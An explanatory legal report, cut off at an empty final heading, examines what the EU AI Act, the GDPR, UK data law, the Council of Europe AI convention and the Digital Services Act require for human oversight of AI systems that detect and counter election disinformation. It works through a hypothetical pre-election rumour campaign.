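# Legal requirements for human oversight of AI-assisted counter-disinformation systems

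## What does an AI-assisted counter-disinformation system do, and where do people decide?

A counter-disinformation system consists of software and the organisation around it, which detect, analyse or respond to disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. (Misinformation is the same content spread without intent to deceive.) Governments, election regulators, online platforms and fact-checkers run such systems, and they increasingly use AI because their staff cannot read every post. Official work in this field often concerns foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which means coordinated, deceptive activity by foreign states, foreign non-state groups or their proxies. Human oversight covers all the arrangements that let people understand, question, override and stop an AI system.

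The rules on human oversight of these systems come from AI law, data protection law, platform regulation, election law, the decrees that set up particular agencies, and human rights treaties. No single statute sets out how much oversight is needed. Which rules apply depends on who runs the system and what stage a case has reached. Researchers and defence institutes have also made many proposals, but these are not binding.

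### A suspected network before an election

In a hypothetical case, several hundred accounts start to claim, five weeks before a parliamentary election, that a leading candidate is hiding a serious illness. No two posts are worded identically. AI-generated pictures of a hospital ward circulate with them, and within two days a few websites that look like local newspapers are reporting the rumour and citing each other. Some of the people sharing it are real voters who dislike the candidate.

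The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025 and found that AI tools were used in 27% of them. Its March threat report lists health rumours about political leaders, fabricated news sites and AI-written posts among the methods of Russian campaigns.

The system first collects posts, usernames, account creation dates, time stamps, locations and links, including data about people who have nothing to do with any campaign. By then, staff have already decided which topics, languages and regions to watch. Kosack and Krüger, researchers at the German Aerospace Center, warn in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* that tuning a system to well-known adversaries leaves blind spots elsewhere.

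Detection flags a post, account or network as suspect. Federico Galli and Giuseppe Contissa explain the usual method in *Disinformazione digitale*, edited by Califano, Fabrizzi and Sartor (2026). Developers train a classifier on a large set of news items that people have labelled true or false. The classifier learns correlations between the labels and features such as exaggerated wording or missing sources, then estimates the probability that a new text is false. It cannot check whether a specific claim, such as a report that a candidate is ill, is true.

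Counting mentions is no safer, because a crude detector would also flag people who are correcting a false claim. After the Bondi Junction stabbings in Sydney in April 2024, social media users named an innocent student as the killer. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who built their study of military countermeasures around this case, note that the 72,000 mentions of his name included many attempts to correct the error.

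Next the software groups accounts that seem independent but share links, publish at matching times or repeat the same messages. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, calls the resulting group an Information Manipulation Set, a provisional collection of accounts, websites, narratives and habits that seem to belong to one operation. He treats the set as a hypothesis. Analysts have to test it against more mundane explanations (ordinary debate, activism, press interest, a platform's own recommendation system) and may split it, merge it with another or discard it. This human decision is easy to overlook but important, because whoever sets the boundary of the set decides whether the angry voters count as part of the network.

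Attribution means working out who is behind a disinformation incident. Scala distinguishes four levels: identifying traces, grouping them into a set, connecting the set to an operator or sponsor, and holding someone politically or legally responsible. Many cases are never connected to a sponsor. EEAS attributed 29% of its 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, leaving about two thirds attributed to neither. These figures cover only what EEAS chose to monitor, but they suggest officials will often have to respond without knowing who is behind an incident.

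Analysts then assess how confident they are and how severe the harm would be if they are right. Scala insists on rating the two separately. Weak evidence may justify urgent monitoring if the target is a critical institution, and a trivial campaign may need only a note in the file even when the evidence is strong. The rumour about the candidate would probably score high on severity but medium on confidence, because real voters are also spreading it. The approach is sensible but untried. Scala proposes a tabletop exercise to test it but reports no results.

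Defenders also have little time to react, especially just before a vote. In its January 2024 threat report, EEAS compared 33 incidents around elections in nine countries and found that activity grew in the last month before voting and again in the last 72 hours.

### The responses, from watching to sanctions

The table sets out what might happen to the network, roughly in order of how far each response intrudes.

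| Response | What happens | The human decision before it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Analysts preserve evidence and go on collecting | Do the flags justify opening a case and keeping the data? |
| Warn the candidate | Officials privately tell the target what they have seen | Is the evidence firm enough to share with one side in an election? |
| Attribute publicly | A government names the operator or sponsor | Does the evidence support the name, and will ministers stand behind it? |
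| Publish a counter-message | Officials or fact-checkers correct the claim | Will a correction spread the rumour further? |
| Refer to a platform | A public body asks a platform to look at accounts, without a legal order | Officials choose which accounts to list; the platform then decides whether they break its rules |
| Label or demote | The platform adds a warning or shows the posts to fewer people | Does the content meet the platform's rule, and who wrote that rule? |
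| Order removal | A court or authority compels the platform to take content down | Is the content unlawful, and does this body have the power? |
| Impose sanctions | A government freezes assets, bans travel or forbids services | In the EU, do the member states agree unanimously that the person meets the listing criteria? |

Other rankings are possible. Scala puts formal attribution in the top class with sanctions and legal action, and puts notifying a platform in the middle, which makes sense for anyone worried that a false accusation would damage the accuser's credibility. In what they call an initial appraisal, Van Diggelen and colleagues rate detection itself as high risk, alongside bans and takedowns, because false positives (lawful or authentic content wrongly flagged) may affect minorities more. Sanctions are hard to place on any scale because they severely affect a few named people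 but, as the EEAS stresses, affect the circulation of content only indirectly. Drafters will put the strictest human check on attribution if they are mainly concerned about diplomatic damage, and on referrals and removals if they are concerned about users' speech.

The steps in the lower half of the table are also harder to take than they appear. The EEAS defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, so linking the hospital rumour to a foreign campaign doesn't by itself give anyone grounds to order its removal. Officials must identify a separate breach of law, such as fraud or illegal financing, or rely on the platform's terms of service.

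### Who runs the system, and by what authority

State detection agencies, such as France's VIGINUM, monitor online content for foreign campaigns. Election regulators look for content that misleads voters about candidates or the vote. Platforms police their own services. Fact-checkers use tools such as Full Fact AI and ClaimBuster to pick out checkable statements during speeches and interviews, and then publish what they find.

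A platform, a state agency and a fact-checker could hold the same list of 300 suspect accounts and be entitled to do different things with it. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, attribute the difference to the source of authority. A platform moderates under a contract with its users, and only on its own service. A state has no such contract and needs a basis in law, and its system would work best if it monitored every platform at once. The platform could suspend the 300 accounts for breaking its terms, the state agency could ask it to do so, and the fact-checker could write an article about them.

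Referrals make this division less clear. If the platform suspends an account because an agency asked it to, the decision is formally private, and the user may never learn that a public body was involved.

When a state restricts speech, human rights law applies a three-part test. The restriction must have a basis in law, pursue an aim listed in the relevant treaty, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Under Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the permitted aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Article 10(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights has a longer list, which includes territorial integrity, public safety and the prevention of crime, and it requires that the restriction be "necessary in a democratic society". Neither list includes fighting disinformation,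 so a state must connect its action to one of the listed aims. Lahmann and colleagues argue that these rights are at stake even when a state system only detects and monitors.

### Approving, supervising and setting the rules

"Human in the loop" can mean several things, which Kosack and Krüger distinguish using terms from the debate on autonomous weapons. A human in the loop can control each step. A human on the loop watches the system run and has a more limited ability to intervene. A human in command decides when and how to use the system. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

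In the election case, an analyst who must approve every referral is in the loop. A shift supervisor who watches the platform's software demote posts, and can halt it, is on the loop. The manager who decided that the software would demote any post scoring above 0.9 is in command, and may not be present when it does so. Kosack and Krüger think that being in command gives too little control to count as meaningful. But on a large platform, such a rule may settle more cases than any reviewer does, and excluding it from the legal duty would leave out much of the decision-making.

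They apply these ideas to a proposed Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System for NATO, which has not been built. The software would find suspect items, gather background data on them and compare both with patterns typical of past campaigns. The next step is to decide whether a campaign exists, which determines whether an alert is raised. They argue that the software can find items and gather data without people, but that a person must be able to redirect the pattern search and only a person may decide whether the result is a real campaign. If that person confirms a campaign, the alert goes out automatically, and others outside the system choose the response.

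Their main reason is security. An adversary who learns the patterns can stage cheap decoy campaigns that set off false alerts until nobody trusts the system. An expert who follows politics daily is more likely to see that a decoy is too clumsy to persuade anyone. They call responsibility and morality "more of a by-product".

The design reflects that priority. As an optional extra, the system could forward flagged items to platforms in its first step, before any person has reviewed them, so that moderators can delete them early. This hardly affects security, since the alert still waits for a human decision, but it matters a great deal to a voter whose post disappears. A law that required only "a human in the loop" somewhere in the system would permit these unreviewed referrals.

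Van Diggelen and colleagues describe two ways of dividing the work. In decision support, software prepares the material and a person decides. The danger is that the person accepts the software's advice without questioning it, which psychologists call automation bias. In teaming, people and software pass tasks back and forth as the workload changes. The researchers concede that AI does not yet work in a team as well as people do. Teaming would also require careful logs, because otherwise nobody could reconstruct who was in charge of a decision at a given moment.

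### Review, escalation and accountability

The term "oversight" tends to cover three duties. Review is the duty to examine a particular output, with the power to change it. For example, an analyst opens the 300 accounts and excludes those that belong to real voters. Escalation is the decision to move a case from analysis to a more serious response, which requires the legal power to do so. Accountability means answering for the result afterwards by giving reasons, hearing complaints and correcting mistakes.

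One person will rarely hold all of them. The analyst who knows the accounts may have no authority to name a foreign government, while the minister who has it may never have seen the accounts. Scala wants analysts to "decide" and institutions to remain accountable, but he also has analysts "recommending interventions", so it is unclear who has the power to escalate. Van Diggelen and colleagues worry that when a machine decides, nobody can be held responsible for, say, silencing a whistleblower. Responsibility can also be unclear when people make every decision. If a real voter loses her account, the analyst can say he only gave advice, the agency can say it only made a request, and the platform can say it relied on the agency.

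### Systems on paper and in use

Lahmann and colleagues distinguish systems that detect and monitor disinformation campaigns from systems that counter them. In 2021, a proposal from Johns Hopkins University and Imperial College London described a detection system that would alert NATO to suspicious activity across platforms and trace its origin. Kosack and Krüger's design builds on this idea. ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research project that also supported the survey, has proposed an early warning system for national armed forces. The EU has funded work on civilian tools. ATHENA's researchers study how AI can expose manipulated content and networks of malicious actors, and vera.ai builds verification software for journalists and fact-checkers.

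The countering systems vary more. Some researchers want AI to reduce the spread of false narratives or attach warning labels. One group has designed software that writes factual replies to false posts and distributes them automatically, so people would do little beyond setting the rules. The EU-funded TITAN project instead coaches users in critical thinking.

Lahmann and colleagues regard van Diggelen and colleagues' plan as the most invasive in their survey. It proposes a team of people and AI, which Lahmann and colleagues place within national armed forces, to defend the public against foreign manipulation. The team would detect hostile content, accounts and campaigns; mitigate them by slowing their spread or offering another version of events; and moderate, through measures ranging from rewarding helpful posts to labelling, takedowns and bans. Ten experts drew up this list of functions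 at a workshop in Adelaide in May 2024. However, the plan reserves bans and removals for cases of absolute necessity and keeps people in control of decisions that affect human values. It is vague about who those people should be, suggesting that they could be a body answerable to an elected government, the users themselves, or leaders of online communities. This is a serious omission because so much depends on where their authority comes from.

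The systems now in use are more modest. In its June activity report, EEAS (2026) describes setting up a FIMI Situational Awareness Hub in 2025 to turn analysis into early warnings and coordinated responses, and agreeing with VIGINUM to group incidents into Information Manipulation Sets. The work it describes around Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025 consisted mostly of monitoring, public exposure, rebuttals and training. Since 2024, users of X have also been asking its chatbot, Grok, to check disputed posts on the spot, and no person reviews the verdict before it appears.

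Britain's election regulator, the Electoral Commission, began a live pilot before the elections of 7 May 2026. Its software looks for deepfake audio and video that misleads voters about the electoral process or falsely depicts candidates, such as a fake clip of a candidate withdrawing. The Commission runs it with a Home Office unit and can refer material to the police or request its removal, according to Eichler (2026), in *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections*. Officials also planned to notify the candidate and inform the public, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), which summarised a Guardian report in January. At that time, the Commission was asking the government for the legal power to order platforms to remove material.

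## What do AI and data protection laws already require?

The EU's AI Act sets out in unusual detail what the people overseeing an AI system must be able to do. But those duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most disinformation detectors. Nobody has to comply with them before 2 December 2027. For now, a voter whom software wrongly links to a foreign campaign must rely mainly on data protection law, which restricts making serious decisions about people without real human involvement.

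### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 binds providers, meaning organisations that develop a system, or have someone develop it for them, and then sell it or put it to use under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers to:

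- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

If a high-risk system had picked out the 300 accounts spreading the hospital rumour, the analyst would need to know what each account's score measures and whether the classifier is less accurate on sarcasm or a minority language. She would also need a way to take real voters off the list before anyone acts on it. Providers must provide for this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that sorts posts by topic could have simpler controls than one that suspends accounts.

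Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give those people support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

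An agency that builds its own detector is both provider and deployer, but its analysts are neither. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), employees who follow their organisation's instructions are not deployers in their own right. The agency therefore can't pass its duties under the Act to its analysts.

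Article 26's most demanding requirement is "authority", which an analyst lacks if they can comment on a list but can't remove anyone from it. The two articles otherwise leave a lot to the deployer. They set no minimum amount of training and no limit on how many cases one reviewer handles, and they don't require a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts. No such rule covers linking a person to a foreign influence operation, although a mistake could also ruin someone's reputation.

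Article 26 requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty fits counter-disinformation work badly. In the election case, the notice would reach the real voters, who could then object, but it would also reach the operators of the fake accounts, who could change their methods. Police follow separate disclosure rules, which a civilian agency could not rely on. Legislators who wanted to bring detectors under the Act would therefore first have to decide when a notice could be delayed.

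### Is a disinformation detector high-risk?

Schmitt, Burchardt and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Regulations on Large Generative AI Models in the Super-Election Year*, argued that AI used to detect and delete disinformation is high-risk under the EU AI Act, for three reasons. First, a general-purpose model can serve high-risk uses, so it should count as high-risk unless its provider can technically prevent them. Second, moderating content affects freedom of expression. Third, Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". In their view, this covers detecting and deleting disinformation because doing so can change a result ("in a positive way, we hope").

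They were working from a text that was not yet final, and their quotation of the elections entry lacks a sentence that appears in the adopted version. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) quotes that sentence, which excludes systems whose output people are "not directly exposed" to. The drafters had campaign logistics tools in mind, but the exclusion also fits a detector whose flags only analysts see.

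The argument from free expression is a good reason to add detectors to Annex III, but the list is exhaustive, so adding them requires a formal amendment.

The remaining claim, about influencing elections, depends on whether "intended" refers to a system's purpose or its effects. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adopt the first reading. A system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general recommender system that also shows people political posts is therefore outside the entry, even if it shifts votes. By the same logic, a detector that exposes a fake story about a candidate would be outside the entry even if it helps that candidate, because its purpose is to find deception. The draft also treats election interference by foreign states as a matter for other EU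 laws, including the Digital Services Act.

This reading is probably right, but it isn't settled, because the May 2026 draft isn't binding and doesn't mention disinformation detectors by name. The closest examples on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page are research and monitoring tools, such as software that tracks what elected officials propose in parliament, and these fall outside the entry.

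Annex III's law enforcement entry is likely to catch more systems. It covers software that police, or others acting for them, use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives an example of a high-risk system that closely resembles a disinformation detector. It analyses users' language, posting patterns and networks, then flags those who may have extremist affiliations. A civilian agency could run nearly identical software to look for coordinated accounts and owe none of the same duties, because the entry depends on what the software's user is doing. Under the draft guidelines, an authority's tasks matter rather than its name, and administrative work is excluded. Since foreign information manipulation is mostly not illegal, most of a state detection agency's work will be administrative.

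Applied to systems in this field, the draft guidelines and the published examples suggest the following.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police software that flags users as likely members of a criminal network | Yes | It profiles people during a criminal investigation |
| Police software that checks whether a video in evidence is a deepfake | Yes | It evaluates the reliability of evidence |
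| A civilian agency's detector that groups suspect accounts for analysts | Probably not | The agency isn't enforcing criminal law, and voters don't see the output |
| A platform's classifier that demotes false posts | Probably not | The platform acts for itself, and the classifier isn't aimed at votes |
| A chatbot that urges voters to back a candidate | Yes | It aims to change votes and talks to voters directly |
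| An election authority's chatbot that gives polling times | No | It gives neutral information |
| Software that automatically sends voters rebuttals of rumours about a candidate | Unclear | Voters see the output, but its purpose may be accuracy, not votes |

The last row matters for the automatic reply systems that some researchers have already designed. The same product is more likely to count as high-risk if its provider describes it as a way to protect a candidate from a smear than if the provider calls it a fact-checking tool. The draft also considers how a provider advertises a system, which should make it harder to avoid the high-risk class by relabelling.

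The European Commission says explicitly that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A provider can still claim an exemption for a listed system that only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past decisions for inconsistencies or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that sorts case files by language could qualify, but software that scores accounts by how suspicious they look could not, because ranking material shapes the reviewer's judgement. A system that profiles people can't be exempt. A provider also can't avoid the duties by splitting one product into several modest parts, because the draft assesses their combined effect on a decision.

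### Who falls outside the Act altogether

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems from the whole Act if organisations supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption can apply to private companies as well as public bodies (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

If a defence ministry ran van Diggelen and colleagues' proposed system purely for defence, the Act would not require it to have a trained overseer, keep a log or notify a wrongly banned user. A civilian agency's detector doesn't benefit from this exemption, but the oversight duties usually don't apply to it either because it isn't high-risk, so a voter would be in much the same position under both systems.

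The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the national security exemption. If a security service and the police share a detector, the European Commission would class it as high-risk whenever the police use falls within Annex III. The provider would then have to build in the oversight features, and the police would have to assign trained people to oversee the system. The security service would still owe no deployer duties, even if its analysts reviewed the same list of accounts on the same software.

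Protecting an election from a foreign state could count as national security, public security or ordinary election administration, and the Act treats these differently. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. It expects this to cause legal uncertainty, and adds that other laws may limit the exemption's effect. A government that runs a detector has an interest in choosing the national security label, so a court would need to look at who receives the flags and what they do with them. If an election regulator routinely used the flags to request removals, it would be difficult to call the system's purpose exclusively national security.

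The oversight duties have not started, even for systems that are clearly high-risk. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, and the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems (those listed in Annex III) will now apply from 2 December 2027. They will therefore not apply during any national election held in the EU before that date.

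### AI-written counter-messages

One human review rule in the AI Act already applies. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk. A grace period that ran until 2 December covered only the machine-readable marks that providers of older systems must add, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

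The European Commission's non-binding guidelines set a fairly high standard for human review. A person with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Correcting the grammar, quickly approving the text or having another AI system check it isn't enough. The public should be able to easily identify and contact whoever holds editorial responsibility.

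Suppose a ministry uses AI to draft a reply to the hospital rumour. An official confirms with the candidate's office that she is well, checks the other claims and approves the text. The ministry then publishes it under its own name with contact details. The ministry doesn't have to label the reply, but it would if the official had only skimmed the draft for spelling mistakes. In a similar example from the guidelines, no label is needed because a public official approves an AI-generated safety warning and a civil protection agency takes responsibility for it.

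The exception is harder to use when responses must go out quickly. It no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after the official has approved it. A ministry that approved one rebuttal and then used software to tailor it into 5,000 public replies would have to review or label the replies. Translations also need a human check. The exception covers only text, so a realistic AI-generated video of the candidate leaving her house in good health would need a label even if officials had reviewed it.

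This is the Act's most concrete description of human review, and it would be a useful model for reviewing flags. But the official only has to check that the message is true, not consider whether a government should be defending one candidate five weeks before a vote. Article 2(3) also removes exempt systems from the entire Act, so a message that a defence ministry produced solely for national security purposes would need neither a review nor a label.

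### When a flag is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The EU Court of Justice reads the article as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

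The Court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21) suggests that this rule could affect a state detection agency even if an analyst looks at the flags its software produces and a platform decides what to do. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score, and when she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only general information. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

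The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

A flag can create the same gap. If an agency's software sends 300 accounts to a platform, and the platform suspends 290 of them within minutes, the platform can't explain why those people looked suspicious, and the agency can say it suspended nobody. On the Court's reasoning, the flag would count as the decision and the agency would be answerable for it. The best evidence of whether the platform relies on the agency's flags would be how often it rejects them. The comparison is limited because the judgment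 concerned credit scores and contracts, and a platform has its own rules to apply. The Court has not yet extended SCHUFA to disinformation flags.

Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. A referral becomes a human decision if an analyst opens the accounts on the list and removes those of real voters, but not if the analyst forwards the list unread. Once an agency has shown enough human involvement, Article 22 gives the person no further protection, however poor the reviewer's judgement was, which creates a bad incentive.

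The effect must also be significant. An entry in an analyst's file probably doesn't qualify by itself, and it would be hard to argue that moving one post down a feed does. Suspending an account is a stronger case, especially if it belongs to a journalist or a candidate during a campaign. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after X had automatically made his account harder to find. The court accepted that the restriction was an automated decision with significant effects, partly because he used the account for his work. An ordinary voter who loses her account for two days might find a significant effect harder to prove, although two days could matter a lot just before an election.

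If a flag falls under Article 22, an agency will usually need a specific law that authorises it and protects the people affected. Posts about an election tend to reveal political opinions, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. Without explicit consent, which no agency could realistically collect, automated decisions using such data require a law serving a substantial public interest. The person flagged could also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the flag, which an agency would be reluctant to give to someone who might be running the disinformation campaign.

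The GDPR doesn't apply to national security activities outside the scope of EU law. It also doesn't cover police work on criminal offences, which comes under a separate directive, or EU bodies such as the EEAS, which follow a separate regulation. Both the directive and the regulation contain limits on automated decisions similar to those in the GDPR.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain and the Council of Europe

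The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing what does or doesn't count. Those regulations could require careful review of flagged accounts or allow a brief glance to count.

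For ordinary personal data, the new British rules are looser than the EU's. Organisations may let software make significant decisions alone if they inform the people affected and allow them to comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including political opinions, so they could often apply to a system that studies election posts. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts because it came after Brexit, although they may take it into account. It is therefore less certain in Britain that a flag could itself be a decision, and an agency could argue that only the platform made one.

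The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Article 8 requires states to ensure adequate transparency and oversight, adapted to the context and the risks. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. The explanatory report gives human review before or after a decision as an example of such a safeguard. The convention doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

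This is much vaguer than Article 14 of the AI Act, but it applies more widely in one respect. The convention covers the use of AI by public authorities and by private actors working for them, without a closed list of high-risk uses. It would therefore cover a civilian detection agency that falls outside Annex III. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

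The convention was not in force at the end of 2025. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, but a signature alone doesn't oblige them to provide the oversight and safeguards in Articles 8 and 15.

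## What review must platforms give when software restricts a post?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets software restrict a post without anyone looking at it first. A person must get involved only if the user complains, and lawyers disagree about how much that person must do. Even so, the DSA gives voters more specific rights against platforms than the AI Act or the Council of Europe convention.

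Suppose one of the real voters in the hospital case thinks the rumour is ridiculous. She copies an AI-generated picture of the ward and adds the caption "Candidate admitted after trying to read her own manifesto". The platform's software matches the picture to others in the suspected campaign and mistakenly removes her post, which was satire.

### The terms and the statement of reasons

Article 14 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires platforms to explain in their terms how they moderate content, including how they use algorithms and human review. It doesn't require them to have a person review posts. Platforms must also enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for freedom of expression. The voter could argue that removing an obvious joke was disproportionate, but she has no right to have a person check the post first.

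Under Article 17, the platform must send her a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. It must tell her:

- what the platform did to the post, and for how long if that is relevant;
- which facts it relied on;
- whether it used software to find the post or to make the decision;
- which law or term it thinks she broke, and why;
- how she can challenge the decision.

This duty covers demotion as well as removal, so a platform that thinks she broke a rule can't secretly show her post to fewer people. A warning label that leaves the post just as visible is not on the list of restrictions, so she probably has no right to a statement or to file a complaint.

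The statement only has to be as specific "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A platform has good reason to keep statements vague, because the operators of the fake accounts receive them too. The voter might therefore learn that she is accused of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" but not why the software linked her to anyone.

### The complaint

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a timely way and restore the post without undue delay if she gives sufficient grounds. The platform has no fixed deadline, which is a problem when the vote is five weeks away. Small companies are exempt unless their platforms are very large.

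A user appealing the restriction of a joke needs to be able to explain the joke, because human review adds little if the reviewer has only the information the software had. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta has since made binding commitments on its complaint system and must implement them within four months of 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

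### Must a person examine every complaint?

Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means" and requires that decisions be made under the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff". Many readers take this to mean that a person must examine each complaint. The law firm Lewis Silkin, for example, wrote in *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) that complaints "must be reviewed by staff".

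Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman disagree in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), arguing that "supervision" leaves room for staff to oversee the complaint system without examining every case. They also rely on recital 58 in the DSA's explanatory preamble, which applies the words "subject to human review" to complaint-handling systems, not to individual complaints.

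Griffin and Stallman argue on practical grounds that reviewing everything would produce bad reviews. Moderators are often poorly paid and have to meet demanding quotas, and people tend to defer to software, so more cases would lead to more rubber-stamping. They also don't think that having an overworked stranger glance at a user's post respects her dignity.

They would instead have a smaller, better-trained team study representative samples of decisions to find and fix the causes of the software's mistakes. Review would be more thorough where more is at stake. Someone who loses an account should generally be able to talk to a person, while someone whose comment is hidden might not. Experts could also give extra attention to sensitive subjects, such as political misinformation before a close election.

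Much of this is persuasive as policy, but as a reading of Article 20(6) it fits the word "supervision" and not the rest of the sentence. The rule applies to "decisions", which the preceding paragraph makes clear are the reasoned answers platforms send to complainants. If software rejects the voter's complaint and an expert examines it in a sample a month later, the rejection was still fully automated. If it were enough that people designed the software and set its rules, the ban on solely automated decisions would ban nothing, because that is true of all moderation software. Recital 58 can't change this, because a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

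The most defensible reading is that a person supervised by better-qualified staff must make or approve each decision, but may use software to prepare it. The text doesn't require a qualified expert to examine every complaint from scratch. Oddly, under this reading software can't grant even an obviously valid complaint on its own.

The volume of complaints is also less of an obstacle than Griffin and Stallman suggest. They point out that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, but users contest only a fraction of removals. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counted 45.3 million complaints that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025. Reviewing each for three minutes would take about 2.3 million hours, the work of roughly 2,500 full-time staff across all the platforms. At 15 minutes each, the platforms would need about 12,600 staff.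 Facebook alone had some 15,000 moderators worldwide, by Griffin and Stallman's figures.

This is only a rough calculation. Platforms would need people who know each language and country, and a better complaint system would attract more complaints. But it suggests that the large platforms could afford to have someone look at each complaint, though it doesn't show how carefully they would look.

### Taking the dispute outside the platform

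Under Article 21, the voter can take the dispute to a certified body that is independent of the platform. She can do this after a complaint to the platform fails, or without complaining first, and she can still go to court. Eleven such bodies now exist, and all are free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays the body's fees whichever side wins.

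Out-of-court dispute settlement is the closest the DSA comes to an independent second opinion, but it has two serious weaknesses in an election. The settlement body has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in a highly complex case, so its decision may arrive long after the vote. The decision also isn't binding. The platform must engage in good faith but may still refuse to restore the post.

Some disputes never get a proper review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, describes a large number of "default decisions", which the Centre makes in the user's favour when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content. The user formally wins, but nobody has considered whether the post was satire. Users have complained that the process falls short of what they expected, particularly over suspended accounts.

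Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the Centre found platforms had decided wrongly in more than 1,700 cases. That is a tiny number compared with the tens of millions of internal complaints, although a few well-reasoned decisions could still lead a platform to change a rule. Sullivan and colleagues worry that the bodies' fees now reward them for the number of cases they handle rather than the quality of their work. They call for empirical study before the flaw becomes "fatal".

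### Appeals, reversals and error rates

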